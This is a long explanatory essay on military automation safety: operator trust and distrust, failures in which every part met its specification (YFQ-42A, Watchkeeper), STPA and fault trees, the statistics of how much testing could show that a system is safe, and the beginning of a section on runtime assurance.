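On 10 March 2015 a UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter crashed off the Florida coast during night training, killing seven Marines and four Louisiana National Guardsmen. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017), a set of slides from two military laboratories, presents the crash as one of two cases in which distrust of automation led to deaths. The other is pilots' long resistance to the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system.

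According to the slides, the crew flew into fog. The cloud base was lower and the visibility worse than their briefing had predicted, and they became disoriented shortly after take-off. They set up the automatic hover, which could have held the helicopter steady, but engaged it far too late.

Brill and colleagues then ask why the crew were reluctant to use automation, and offer no answer. The late engagement shows low reliance, but distrust is only one possible explanation, and none of the crew survived to give their reasons. A crew that sets up a function probably means to use it. Disoriented pilots may not realise how much trouble they are in, or may be too busy regaining control to press another button. This crew may also have practised the function too little, or trusted their own flying more than the automation.

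Press reports of the investigation point towards judgment and supervision. Marine Corps Times' *Black Hawk tragedy orders were ignored and 11 men died* (2015) reports that investigators found one pilot was chosen for the mission partly because of his reputation as "aggressive". An aggressive pilot might well be slow to hand over control, but as much from confidence in himself as from doubt about the machine. Better training in the automatic hover might have saved the crew whatever the reason for the delay, but the crash is poor evidence that distrust of automation causes deaths.

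A clearer case of too little reliance came after the F/A-18 shootdown. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so Hawley says the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction was never tested.

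### What false alarms do to pilots

Cafarelli and Hansman (2010), in *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, tested how false alarms affect reliance. MIT released the report in 2010, but its report number suggests it dates from 1998. US Air Force F-16 pilots flew combat and non-combat missions in a realistic simulator with a missile warning sensor. The sensor had two levels of automation, and the researchers tried three false alarm rates.

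As false alarms increased, the pilots trusted the sensor less and preferred the lower level of automation. They also reacted more slowly to alerts, and more missiles hit them. Yet even pilots who said they had little trust in the sensor preferred some automation to none. Cafarelli and Hansman attribute this to the task being so difficult and dangerous that an unreliable aid was better than none.

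In the scenarios tested, pilots survived better with the higher level of automation. A pilot who correctly judged the sensor unreliable could therefore still be worse off if she turned the automation down. Calibrated trust alone doesn't determine how much to rely on a system, because that also depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A pilot who dodges a missile that isn't there may lose a little time and position, but a Patriot crew that fires at a missile that isn't there may kill an ally. Automatic action could therefore be justified in the cockpit but not in the Patriot van, even if the false alarm rate were the same.

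### A little knowledge of AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automation, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is reliable. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveying 1,000 adults in each of nine countries in Europe, Asia, North America and Oceania. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they were representative of urban adults.

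Respondents had to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, with help from an aid described as either a person or an AI. The researchers varied how competent and well tested the aid was said to be, and looked at whether its advice changed people's answers.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how competent the aid was said to be also affected the results.

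If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on a new system could make its operators more prone to overtrust. But the survey didn't follow anyone as they learned, so the knowledgeable respondents may have differed from the others in other ways. The respondents were also civilians who faced no danger or consequences. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in, because there is no reason to think the junior personnel who identify aircraft would judge differently.

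*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption. It finds that people from the US Military Academy at West Point had better-calibrated views of AI and less automation bias than the general public. It describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and concludes that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the bias. But comparing these two groups can't show whether the difference comes from what the academy teaches or from the kind of people it admits. Patriot crews in 2003 were also trained, but the Army had taught them to trust the system.

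### When can a supervisor correct the system?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for human judgment over the use of force. Commanders and developers have long claimed that air defence systems are under "positive human control", but Hawley says no one has clearly defined the phrase and in practice it can mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

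A supervisor needs time to check the system's judgement. A minute might be enough to call a neighbouring battery about a suspicious track. In ten seconds, an operator can do little more than accept or reject the computer's classification, and if he refuses every uncertain shot, the system becomes almost useless.

To check a computer's classification, an operator needs information that the computer hasn't already used. In the Tornado case, the lack of an IFF reply helped the computer classify the aircraft as a missile. The crew then took the same lack of a reply as confirmation, so their check relied partly on the same evidence as the computer's classification. A data link showing a pair of friendly jets on their way home would have given the crew a reason to doubt it.

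Practice is harder to provide, because a supervisor of a reliable system rarely has to intervene. The general who ordered Hawley's study of the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at staying alert while nothing happens, and they lose skills they don't use. Simulators can help, but the extreme situations that most need human intervention are also the hardest to simulate. Hawley concludes that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate.

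Sometimes a supervisor can prevent an error simply by waiting, if allowed to. If the British board was right that the computer would have reclassified the Tornado, the crew needed only to hold fire for longer, without working out what the object was. But a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for them, and doctrine told them to engage early. Whether waiting a few more seconds is worth the risk depends on how often such alarms are real, and that should have been worked out before the war.

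### Training, better information and limits on automatic fire

After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. It also rewrote the software and tried out a new command post with more people and a better view of the airspace. A unit trained for the operational test of these changes in 2005 and 2006. Hawley's team observed the unit and found that it completed its training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common.

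Poorly trained crews might have failed with any design, so the test can't show whether the new one was good. It does show that a training course can be complete on paper and still not produce competent supervisors. Ten years later Hawley wrote that courses were not substantially longer, that soldiers moved on before they became proficient, and that the same kinds of error still appeared when tests departed from the script. He wants training built around hard cases, so that crews learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely.

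Other fixes depend less on the operator. The Ministry of Defence accepted recommendations to check every aircraft's IFF with a control authority after take-off and to make the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure. Either change might have alerted the Tornado's crew to the fault in time to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. The Defense Science Board wanted the military to fix Mode 4, which had also performed badly in training exercises, and to create safe return corridors for aircraft.

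The Defense Science Board also called for operators to have more control over what Patriot does. Hawley agrees, but he doesn't want to abolish automatic fire, because a large ballistic missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. He objects that Patriot's automatic mode is almost all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

Restricting automatic fire to certain types of target is a possible compromise, but it is only as reliable as the software that identifies the target, unless the operators have another way to identify it. For example, a rule that allowed automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, and required a human decision for everything else, might have saved the Tornado, which the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile. The same rule would not have saved the F/A-18, because the system had reported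 a ballistic missile.

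## Why do systems fail when each part works as specified?

An aircraft can crash even when every sensor, computer and actuator on board meets its specification. In such a failure by interaction, one part may depend on a false assumption about another, or two sensible responses may be dangerous in combination.

An aircraft that flies itself works in a loop. Sensors measure quantities such as airspeed, and software uses the measurements to estimate what it can't measure directly, such as the aircraft's weight or whether it has landed. A control law, the rule that converts estimates into commands, then moves the control surfaces and sets the throttle. An operator watches some of this on a screen and can step in. Engineers who have tested the control law only with correct estimates don't know what it will do with a wrong one.

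### A wrong weight after take-off

On 6 April 2026, at about 1 p.m., General Atomics' prototype collaborative combat aircraft, the YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. The company announced the crash that day in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). The YFQ-42A had first flown in August 2025. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company paused flight tests and continued ground tests.

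General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a 21 May news release, attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and what it calls technical authorities endorsed the change. Flights resumed on 20 May, a spokesperson told Defense One (2026), just over six weeks after the crash. The company's president told Aviation Week that the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, 2026).

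This account comes from the maker's news release, not an accident report. The Air Force took part in the review, which makes the account more credible, but the release omits how large the error was, where the wrong figure came from, and why eight months of flying had not exposed it.

An aircraft stays up when its lift equals its weight, and lift grows with the square of speed. If an aircraft is 10 per cent heavier than the weight the autopilot is using, it needs about 5 per cent more speed than the autopilot has calculated, because the square root of 1.1 is 1.049.

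An error in the calculated centre of gravity can be worse. A conventionally stable aircraft has its centre of gravity slightly ahead of its neutral point, which is where the extra lift acts when a gust raises the nose. That lift pushes the nose back down, with a strength proportional to the distance between the two points. If the autopilot's figure for that distance is 10 centimetres but the real centre of gravity is 6 centimetres further back than calculated, the aircraft has only 40 per cent of the expected stability. A tail movement based on the expected stability may then swing the nose too far, and just after take-off there is very little height in which to recover.

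The company has left out the details that would show whether the YFQ-42A crash was a failure by interaction. If a programmer got a formula wrong, the autopilot didn't meet its specification, and a component test should have caught the mistake. But if the autopilot calculated correctly from a fuel figure or a loading table that didn't match the aircraft on the runway, each part could have passed its own test.

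### A landing that the computer missed

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone with a wingspan of about 11 metres that takes off and lands automatically. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), its on-board computer has full authority over the flying controls, so the crew in the ground station can control the aircraft only by sending commands to the computer. The aircraft has no wheel brakes and relies on an arrestor system to stop on the runway.

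On 13 June 2018, Watchkeeper drone WK050 was landing at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* gives the sequence of events from the Ministry of Defence's report. The drone touched down beyond its planned point and veered right. The computer didn't register the landing, so near the end of the runway the drone automatically aborted and climbed away to try again. At 40 feet the pilot cut the engine. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point, less than a mile from a school that was holding its sports day.

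The report concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident". If the crew had done nothing, the drone would have completed its go-around and could have made another approach. That is probably right, but the drone would not have started a go-around if the computer had registered the landing. Naming only the pilot's action as the cause encourages retraining pilots rather than changing the landing logic or the display.

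The computer's decision to climb and the pilot's decision to stop the engine each made sense for a different state of the aircraft. A drone without brakes should climb if it is running out of runway and its computer has no record of a landing. A pilot who sees a landed drone veering to one side might well want to stop the engine. On the ground, that command would probably have ended the incident with little damage, but at 40 feet it left the drone without the power to go around. If the pilot was reacting to the landing, the decision was reasonable but came too late.

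The go-around and the engine cut both worked as their designers intended. The missed touchdown is harder to classify, because the cause could have been a faulty sensor or a landing outside the conditions the software allowed for. The Ministry of Defence (2019) removed technical details of the contractor's system when it released the report under freedom of information law, so outsiders can follow the events better than the logic behind them.

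An earlier Watchkeeper, WK031, crashed at the same airport in October 2014 because of the opposite error. FlightGlobal reports that in turbulent weather the computer registered a touchdown while the drone was still in the air. It pitched the nose down, as it would after a landing, and the drone dived into the ground. The system had indicated a landing to the crew, who learned of the crash from a radio call.

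The WK031 inquiry found that the computer had worked "as designed but not as intended". Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, preferred to call its logic "not fit for purpose", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*. Testers who checked the computer against its specification would have passed it, because the mistake was in the specification.

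A spare computer would not have helped either. Watchkeeper already carries two, with a monitor that compares their health and chooses between them. This protects the drone if one breaks down, but two healthy computers that apply the same logic to the same false signal will make the same mistake.

There is no simple rule about when the crew should intervene. WK031's crew had no reason to act until it was too late, whereas WK050's pilot acted and lost the aircraft. In 2015 the crew of a third drone, WK006, selected its "master override" after two failed landing attempts, and the drone hit the runway at 35 degrees nose-down, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016).

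### System-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find how a design could lead to accidents before anyone flies it. She writes in the *STPA Handbook* that the method assumes unsafe interactions can cause accidents even when no component has failed.

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a computer or a person, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also keeps a process model, which is its picture of the state of that process. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a lander whose legs vibrate as they unfold, producing a touchdown signal in mid-air. The computer's process model changes to "on the ground", so the computer disables the thrusters and the lander crashes, in much the same way as WK031 did.

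*STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) lists four steps in the analysis: defining its purpose, modelling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions and identifying loss scenarios. To illustrate these steps, this section uses an invented uncrewed jet whose autopilot needs the aircraft's weight as an input. The example is not a reconstruction of the YFQ-42A crash.

The analysts define the purpose by listing the losses they want to prevent, in this case the destruction of the jet and injury to people on the ground. They then look for hazards. Slides from INCOSE, a systems engineering society, define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst environmental conditions. One hazard is that the jet lifts off at too low a speed to stay under control at its actual weight. The corresponding safety constraint is that the jet must not lift off below the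 minimum speed for its actual weight and balance.

The control structure is a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they get. The ground crew load fuel and weapons and enter the load in a mission computer. The computer combines this with the fuel gauge readings and passes a weight and centre of gravity to the autopilot, which chooses the take-off speed and moves the tail. A remote operator, who can cut the engine, sees the airspeed but not the weight the autopilot used to choose the take-off speed. Drawing the diagram already reveals a gap, because no one gets feedback on whether the weight is right.

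The analysts then take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives them four ways to consider.

| How the command could be unsafe | Autopilot raises the nose for take-off | Operator cuts the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The jet reaches the end of the runway still on the ground | The jet leaves the runway under power |
| Given in the wrong situation | The jet is too slow for its actual weight | The jet is in the air and too low to glide to a safe landing |
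| Given too early, too late or out of order | The nose rises too late to clear a fence | The jet no longer has room to stop |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The nose keeps rising until the wing stalls | Does not apply, because it is a single command |

The engine column shows that "the operator must be able to cut the engine" is an incomplete requirement, because pressing the same button prevents a loss on the runway but causes one a few seconds later.

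Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about. The autopilot might raise the nose too early because it has the wrong weight, either because the ground crew entered yesterday's load or because a fuel gauge reads low. It might also get the balance wrong although every number is correct. For example, the mission computer might measure the centre of gravity from the nose, while the autopilot's programmers assumed that it measures from the front of the wing. The jet would then be unsafe to fly even though both teams had met their specifications.

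The scenarios lead to new requirements. If the autopilot adds 10 per cent to its calculated minimum speed, it can tolerate an actual weight up to 21 per cent above its figure, because lift rises with the square of speed and 1.1 squared is 1.21. To catch a larger error, the autopilot could compare its acceleration along the runway with the expected value and abandon the take-off if the difference is too great. With the same thrust, a jet 25 per cent heavier accelerates about 20 per cent more slowly. A weak engine would also trigger this check, and is also a good reason to stop. Balance barely affects acceleration, so the ground crew would have to check it separately, for instance by weighing the load on each wheel.

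### Fault trees and the trouble with multiplying

The traditional alternative to STPA is a fault tree. Analysts start with an accident and work backwards through the events that could cause it, joining them with "and" where all must happen and "or" where any one is enough. If they know how often each part fails, they can calculate how often the accident should happen. STPA gives no such number, so a programme manager can't use it to judge whether a scenario is likely enough to be worth a redesign.

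A calculated failure rate can be far too low if it assumes that parts fail independently. Suppose an aircraft has two airspeed probes, each blocked on one flight in 1,000. If the blockages are independent, both probes are blocked on one flight in a million. But if half of each probe's blockages come from long flights through cloud that blocks both probes, both are blocked on about one flight in 2,000.

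Watchkeeper has two airspeed probes from different manufacturers. The inquiry into the 2017 loss of WK042 found that blockages from prolonged flying in cloud and precipitation had given the computer a wrong airspeed, as quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 200762*, a user-edited page. The flight control software's response made the aircraft pitch up and down and fly unstably close to the stall.

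A fault tree can include shared causes and an event such as "autopilot uses the wrong weight", but the analyst has to think of that event first, and there is no failure rate for two teams measuring from different places. STPA is more likely to prompt her to consider such an event because she has to examine every command and piece of feedback, although she can still draw the diagram wrongly or leave out a controller.

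Advocates of STPA make the stronger claim that it finds every scenario that traditional hazard analysis finds, and others besides. The INCOSE slides illustrate this with a diagram, but the diagram contains no data. The *STPA Primer*, a tutorial on the method, refers to evaluations in many academic papers and has a chapter on real systems. To establish which method finds more, researchers would have to give separate teams the same design and the same number of hours, then compare their lists with what went wrong in service. Otherwise a longer list may only reflect more time or a more experienced team. Until such comparisons clearly favour one method, it seems sensible to use STPA to look for dangerous interactions and fault trees to estimate how often known parts will fail.

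### What to test where the parts meet

Component tests show that each part works with the inputs its testers chose. A tester of the whole aircraft also needs to know what each part assumes about the others. For every number that passes between parts, someone should have written down its units, reference point, allowed range and maximum age, and what happens if it is missing or wrong.

The tester then has to deliberately break those assumptions. Many test programmes cut off a signal to see whether the software detects the loss. A plausible wrong value is a harder test, because nothing looks broken. For the invented jet, the tester could enter a weight 10 per cent too low in a simulator, then 25 per cent, and move the centre of gravity backwards until the autopilot loses control. This would give a measured limit that the ground crew could compare with the errors they actually make when loading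 the aircraft.

Some of this work needs real hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic system for grasping space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Software monitors detected faults that the researchers injected. The physical tests also exposed hardware limitations that affected requirements which had appeared satisfactory in simulation.

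Tests should also include operators, because testers can't assume, as Patriot's did, that crews will make up for a system's errors. Watchkeeper's testers could have put crews in a simulator, made the computer fail to detect a touchdown, and counted how many crews cut the engine during the climb. If several did, the display or the engine-cut logic would have needed to change, even if every crew had passed its course. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a later head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales, the manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence over two crashes in 2017. Janes reported that his complaints included "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works" and not making the most of simulation.

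A software fix makes some earlier evidence out of date. After a change like the YFQ-42A's, a tester would want to reproduce the original failure with the old software and check that it no longer occurs with the new. She would also want to retest anything else that uses the weight estimate, since correcting the estimate can disrupt a control law that engineers had tuned around the error.

Nobody can test every combination of the values that pass between a system's parts. If there are ten values and each can be in five conditions, there are 9,765,625 combinations, and a simulator that ran one a minute would need more than 18 years. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to run, and they can base that choice on scenarios from an analysis like STPA.

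## How much testing would show that a system is safe?

Testers can't try every combination of conditions, but they can fly the whole aircraft and count its failures. If a drone may crash no more than once in 100,000 hours, it has to fly about 300,000 hours without a crash before its testers can be confident that it meets the limit. The civil target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would require about three billion hours without such a failure, far more than any test programme could fly.

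### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose an aircraft fails at a constant rate of r times per hour. Its chance of flying T hours without a failure is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r, the test must be long enough that an aircraft failing at rate r would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a failure. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT = 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20, so the aircraft must fly for about 3/r hours without a failure.

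If one failure occurs during the test, the required test length T rises to about 4.7/r. The chance of seeing no more than one failure is e^(−rT) × (1 + rT), which falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 4.74.

The table applies both results to an invented drone, a military safety target and the civil safety target. The military target comes from *RA1230 Issue 6* by Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA), under which the assessed probability of losing an aircraft to a technical fault should be no more than one in a million per flying hour.

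| Allowed rate | Fleet | Test with no failures | Test with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours (invented drone) | 100 aircraft, 300 hours a year each | 300,000 hours, or 10 years | 474,000 hours, or 16 years |
| One in a million hours (UK military) | 100 aircraft, 300 hours a year each | 3 million hours, or 100 years | 4.74 million hours, or 158 years |
| One in a billion hours (civil) | 1,000 aircraft, 1,000 hours a year each | 3 billion hours, or 3,000 years | 4.74 billion hours, or 4,740 years |

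Even a good aircraft may fail such a test. A drone that crashes on average once in 300,000 hours is three times as safe as required, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of flying 300,000 hours without a crash. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would have to be almost 60 times as safe as required.

Software can be modelled as failing at a constant rate even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that failures occur at random because the program receives a stream of inputs from its surroundings, and a few of them trigger a fault. The rate therefore stays constant only while the software and the mix of inputs stay the same.

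### Where one in a billion comes from

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the civil target comes from an overall aim of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. European certification guidance uses the same figure as an approximate meaning of "extremely improbable", according to a summary by the training firm Sassofia (2024).

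The target is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

Demonstrating the target by testing would take three billion hours of flying, which nobody attempts. For hardware, engineers measure how often parts fail and combine the rates in a fault tree. Software faults are design mistakes, and a new program has no record of past failures to measure. Civil authorities instead set how rigorously a company must develop the software, according to how bad its failure could be. Littlewood and Strigini object that authorities are then requiring a very low failure probability but, because nobody can prove the software achieves it, certifying the software by another method that is insufficient.

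### The argument that testing can't reach the target

Butler and Finelli of NASA published their paper in the same year as Littlewood and Strigini. Both papers argue that no practical amount of testing can confirm ultra-high reliability in software, and discuss ways around the problem.

One approach is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from another program and found that the last fault they needed to remove would take about 340,000 years to appear.

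Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. The chance that the vote goes wrong in an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as one in 100 if they don't. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would produce. Some inputs are difficult to handle, so different programmers get the same ones wrong. Showing that versions almost never fail together would take as many hours of testing as showing that a single program is ultra-reliable.

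A good track record is weaker evidence of safety than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure can give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. By a similar calculation, a development method that has succeeded on all ten of its past projects still has a one in 12 chance of failing on the next.

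Neither paper shows that airliner software is unsafe. It may meet the target, but nobody could know until it had been in service for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini advise designing systems so that their safety doesn't depend on ultra-reliable software. They cite UK nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

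The argument is convincing for the civil target, but it doesn't rule out testing for less demanding ones. Butler and Finelli call anything between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 10 million "moderate reliability", and the drone's limit is in the middle of that range. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defence laboratory, shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts it is practical in every case. He warns that where engineers can quantify it, they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

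### Starting from what engineers already know

The 3/r rule ignores everything engineers knew about the aircraft before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference uses that knowledge. The assessor states only beliefs she can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. She then calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

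Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to a self-driving car that has to match the fatality rate of human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Under the 3/r rule, the car must drive 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human needs only 69 million miles, but one who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

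The first assessor starts at 90 per cent confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95 per cent, or 19 to 1, she needs a test that roughly doubles her odds. The second assessor starts at 10 per cent, or 1 to 9, so his test has to multiply his odds by 171.

By the same calculation, an assessor who was already 90 per cent confident that the hypothetical drone crashes no more than once in 10 million hours could cut its test from 300,000 hours to about 75,000, or two and a half years. An assessor with equivalent confidence about an airliner would still need about 750 million hours of testing, or 750 years.

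The result depends on what justifies the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and from the record of similar systems. That seems reasonable for a monitor with a few well-understood rules. It is much harder to see what would justify such confidence in a neural network that recognises other aircraft in camera images. A failure during the test also greatly increases the mileage needed. To support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles after one death, the confident assessor needs 3.9 billion miles, more than three times what the 4.7/r rule requires.

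### Testing for a narrower job

Engineers can also make a more limited safety claim. A drone that flies only over an empty range is unlikely to hurt anyone if it crashes, so its owner can accept a higher failure rate, and testers have fewer conditions to sample. Zhao and colleagues give the example of industrial or farm vehicles in restricted areas. If such a vehicle is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, an assessor with a strong prior belief in its safety needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles.

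These miles count fully only for the conditions in which the vehicle drove them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much they count in other conditions. In their example, a self-driving car that has operated safely through autumn and winter must now operate in spring and summer, when the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14 to 9 per cent. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new conditions are no worse, a thousand failure-free scenarios from the colder months replace only about 120 scenarios in the new conditions.

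That is little credit for earlier test hours when a system moves to easier conditions. If a drone tested in the desert moved to the North Atlantic, nobody could be 90 per cent confident that the new conditions were no worse, so the earlier hours would presumably count for even less.

### What validates the simulator?

Simulation produces far more test hours than flying or driving. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million, according to Zhao and colleagues. Butler and Finelli calculated that a single copy of an ultra-reliable flight control program would take more than a million years to produce one failure, and they assumed testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Cheap computing has weakened the objection that such testing would take too long, because a million simulated copies running at once would need about 14 months.

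Testers can speed this up further by simulating rare conditions more often than they occur and correcting for the difference afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose testers estimate that a dangerous gust occurs on one flight in 100,000. They simulate 1,000 flights with the gust, and the drone crashes on 100 of them. They multiply one in ten by one in 100,000 to estimate one such crash per million flights. But if the gust actually occurs on one flight in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low, however many simulations they run.

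Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such approaches typically require validated simulation models, detailed data or fully specified prior beliefs. Real flights can validate a simulator for common conditions, but few flights take place in the rare conditions that testers most need to simulate.

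The 3/r rule also applies to hazards the simulator leaves out. Suppose it omits a kind of icing that would bring down the drone once in 50,000 hours. No amount of simulated flying would reveal this. Testers would need 150,000 real flight hours without a crash to be 95 per cent confident that no hazard that frequent is missing. Deliberately flying into ice would take much less time, but testers would first have to think of icing as a possible hazard. A simulated crash is therefore strong evidence against a design if engineers can trace it to a real fault, but even a billion simulated hours without a crash are much weaker evidence that the design is safe.

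### What counts as a test of a learned component?

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. This is a poor guide for a neural network, which runs largely the same code on every image. Testers instead need to cover the conditions in which the network will operate. Salako and Muhammad describe dividing a car's records into slices. One slice could be driving through a city junction with traffic lights, by day, on a dry road, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. By the 3/r rule, 50,000 correct decisions in a slice support a claim that the error rate there is below about one in 17,000.

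Even this assumes that each decision is a separate test. A network that identifies the same truck ten times in one second hasn't passed ten independent tests, and Salako and Muhammad say the assumption of independence is approximate at best. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for correlation between tests by including the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed.

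The records also have to show what kind of error occurred. A safety monitor can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should. Salako and Muhammad show that if the records don't distinguish between these errors, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

After a monitor intervenes, it may be hard to tell whether there was an error. If it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. To find out, analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so even evidence from real operation can depend on a simulator. The same applies to an aircraft that pulls up automatically.

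### Does a software update reset the count?

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Strictly, then, any change to the software means that testing must start again. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a small correction matters because it may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one.

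Suppose the operators of the 100 invented drones update the software every three months, and the fleet flies 7,500 hours on each version. If a version has no crashes in that time, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it crashes less than once in 2,500 hours, a rate 40 times the limit.

Discarding every earlier hour seems wasteful when the change is minor. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much credit the new version can take if the old one has driven 69 million miles without a death:

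- If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles.
- If she is 99 per cent confident, it needs about 19 million.
- If she is 80 per cent confident, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is more than the old version originally needed, because the assessor had separate reasons to believe that the old version met its goal, whereas she assumes only that the new one is probably no worse. She might be 99 per cent confident of that after a change to a maintenance log. Retraining a network can alter its response to every image, so she would need separate evidence to be that confident. The 2026 method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues doesn't yet help, because it assumes that the software stays the same.

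Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system could keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned software changes. They call this a first approximation, because each update changes the failures the safety system has to catch.

### An enemy who looks for the failure

All these calculations assume that the conditions that trigger a failure occur by chance, but in war an enemy may look for them. Suppose a pattern of radar signals makes the drone lose track of its position, and the pattern occurs naturally once in 10 million hours. The drone would almost certainly pass a test of 300,000 hours. An enemy who discovered the pattern could transmit it on every sortie, and every drone with the same software would fail. The failure rate would then depend on what the enemy knows, which testers can't sample and which may change suddenly. Butler and Finelli note that a changing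 failure rate requires even more testing than a constant one, and they considered only changes during a mission.

Waiting for more evidence can also be risky in defence. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from an enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, while protection from a system's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs. If an air force spent ten years testing the hypothetical drone, the aircraft might prove reliable, but enemies might have learned to shoot it down by then.

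The air force therefore needs separate evidence about accidents and attacks. It can get an accident rate from ordinary flying. For attacks, it can employ a team to look for weaknesses using the knowledge and equipment an enemy might have. Any weakness the team finds is real, but if it finds none, the air force still has no failure rate for attacks.

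## How can a controller be flown when its behaviour cannot be verified?

Runtime assurance lets an aircraft fly under a controller that nobody can verify, because a simpler, verified system can take over. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system applies runtime assurance to human pilots. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research, has flown with a software controller that learned air combat in simulation.

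### Monitor, switch and backup

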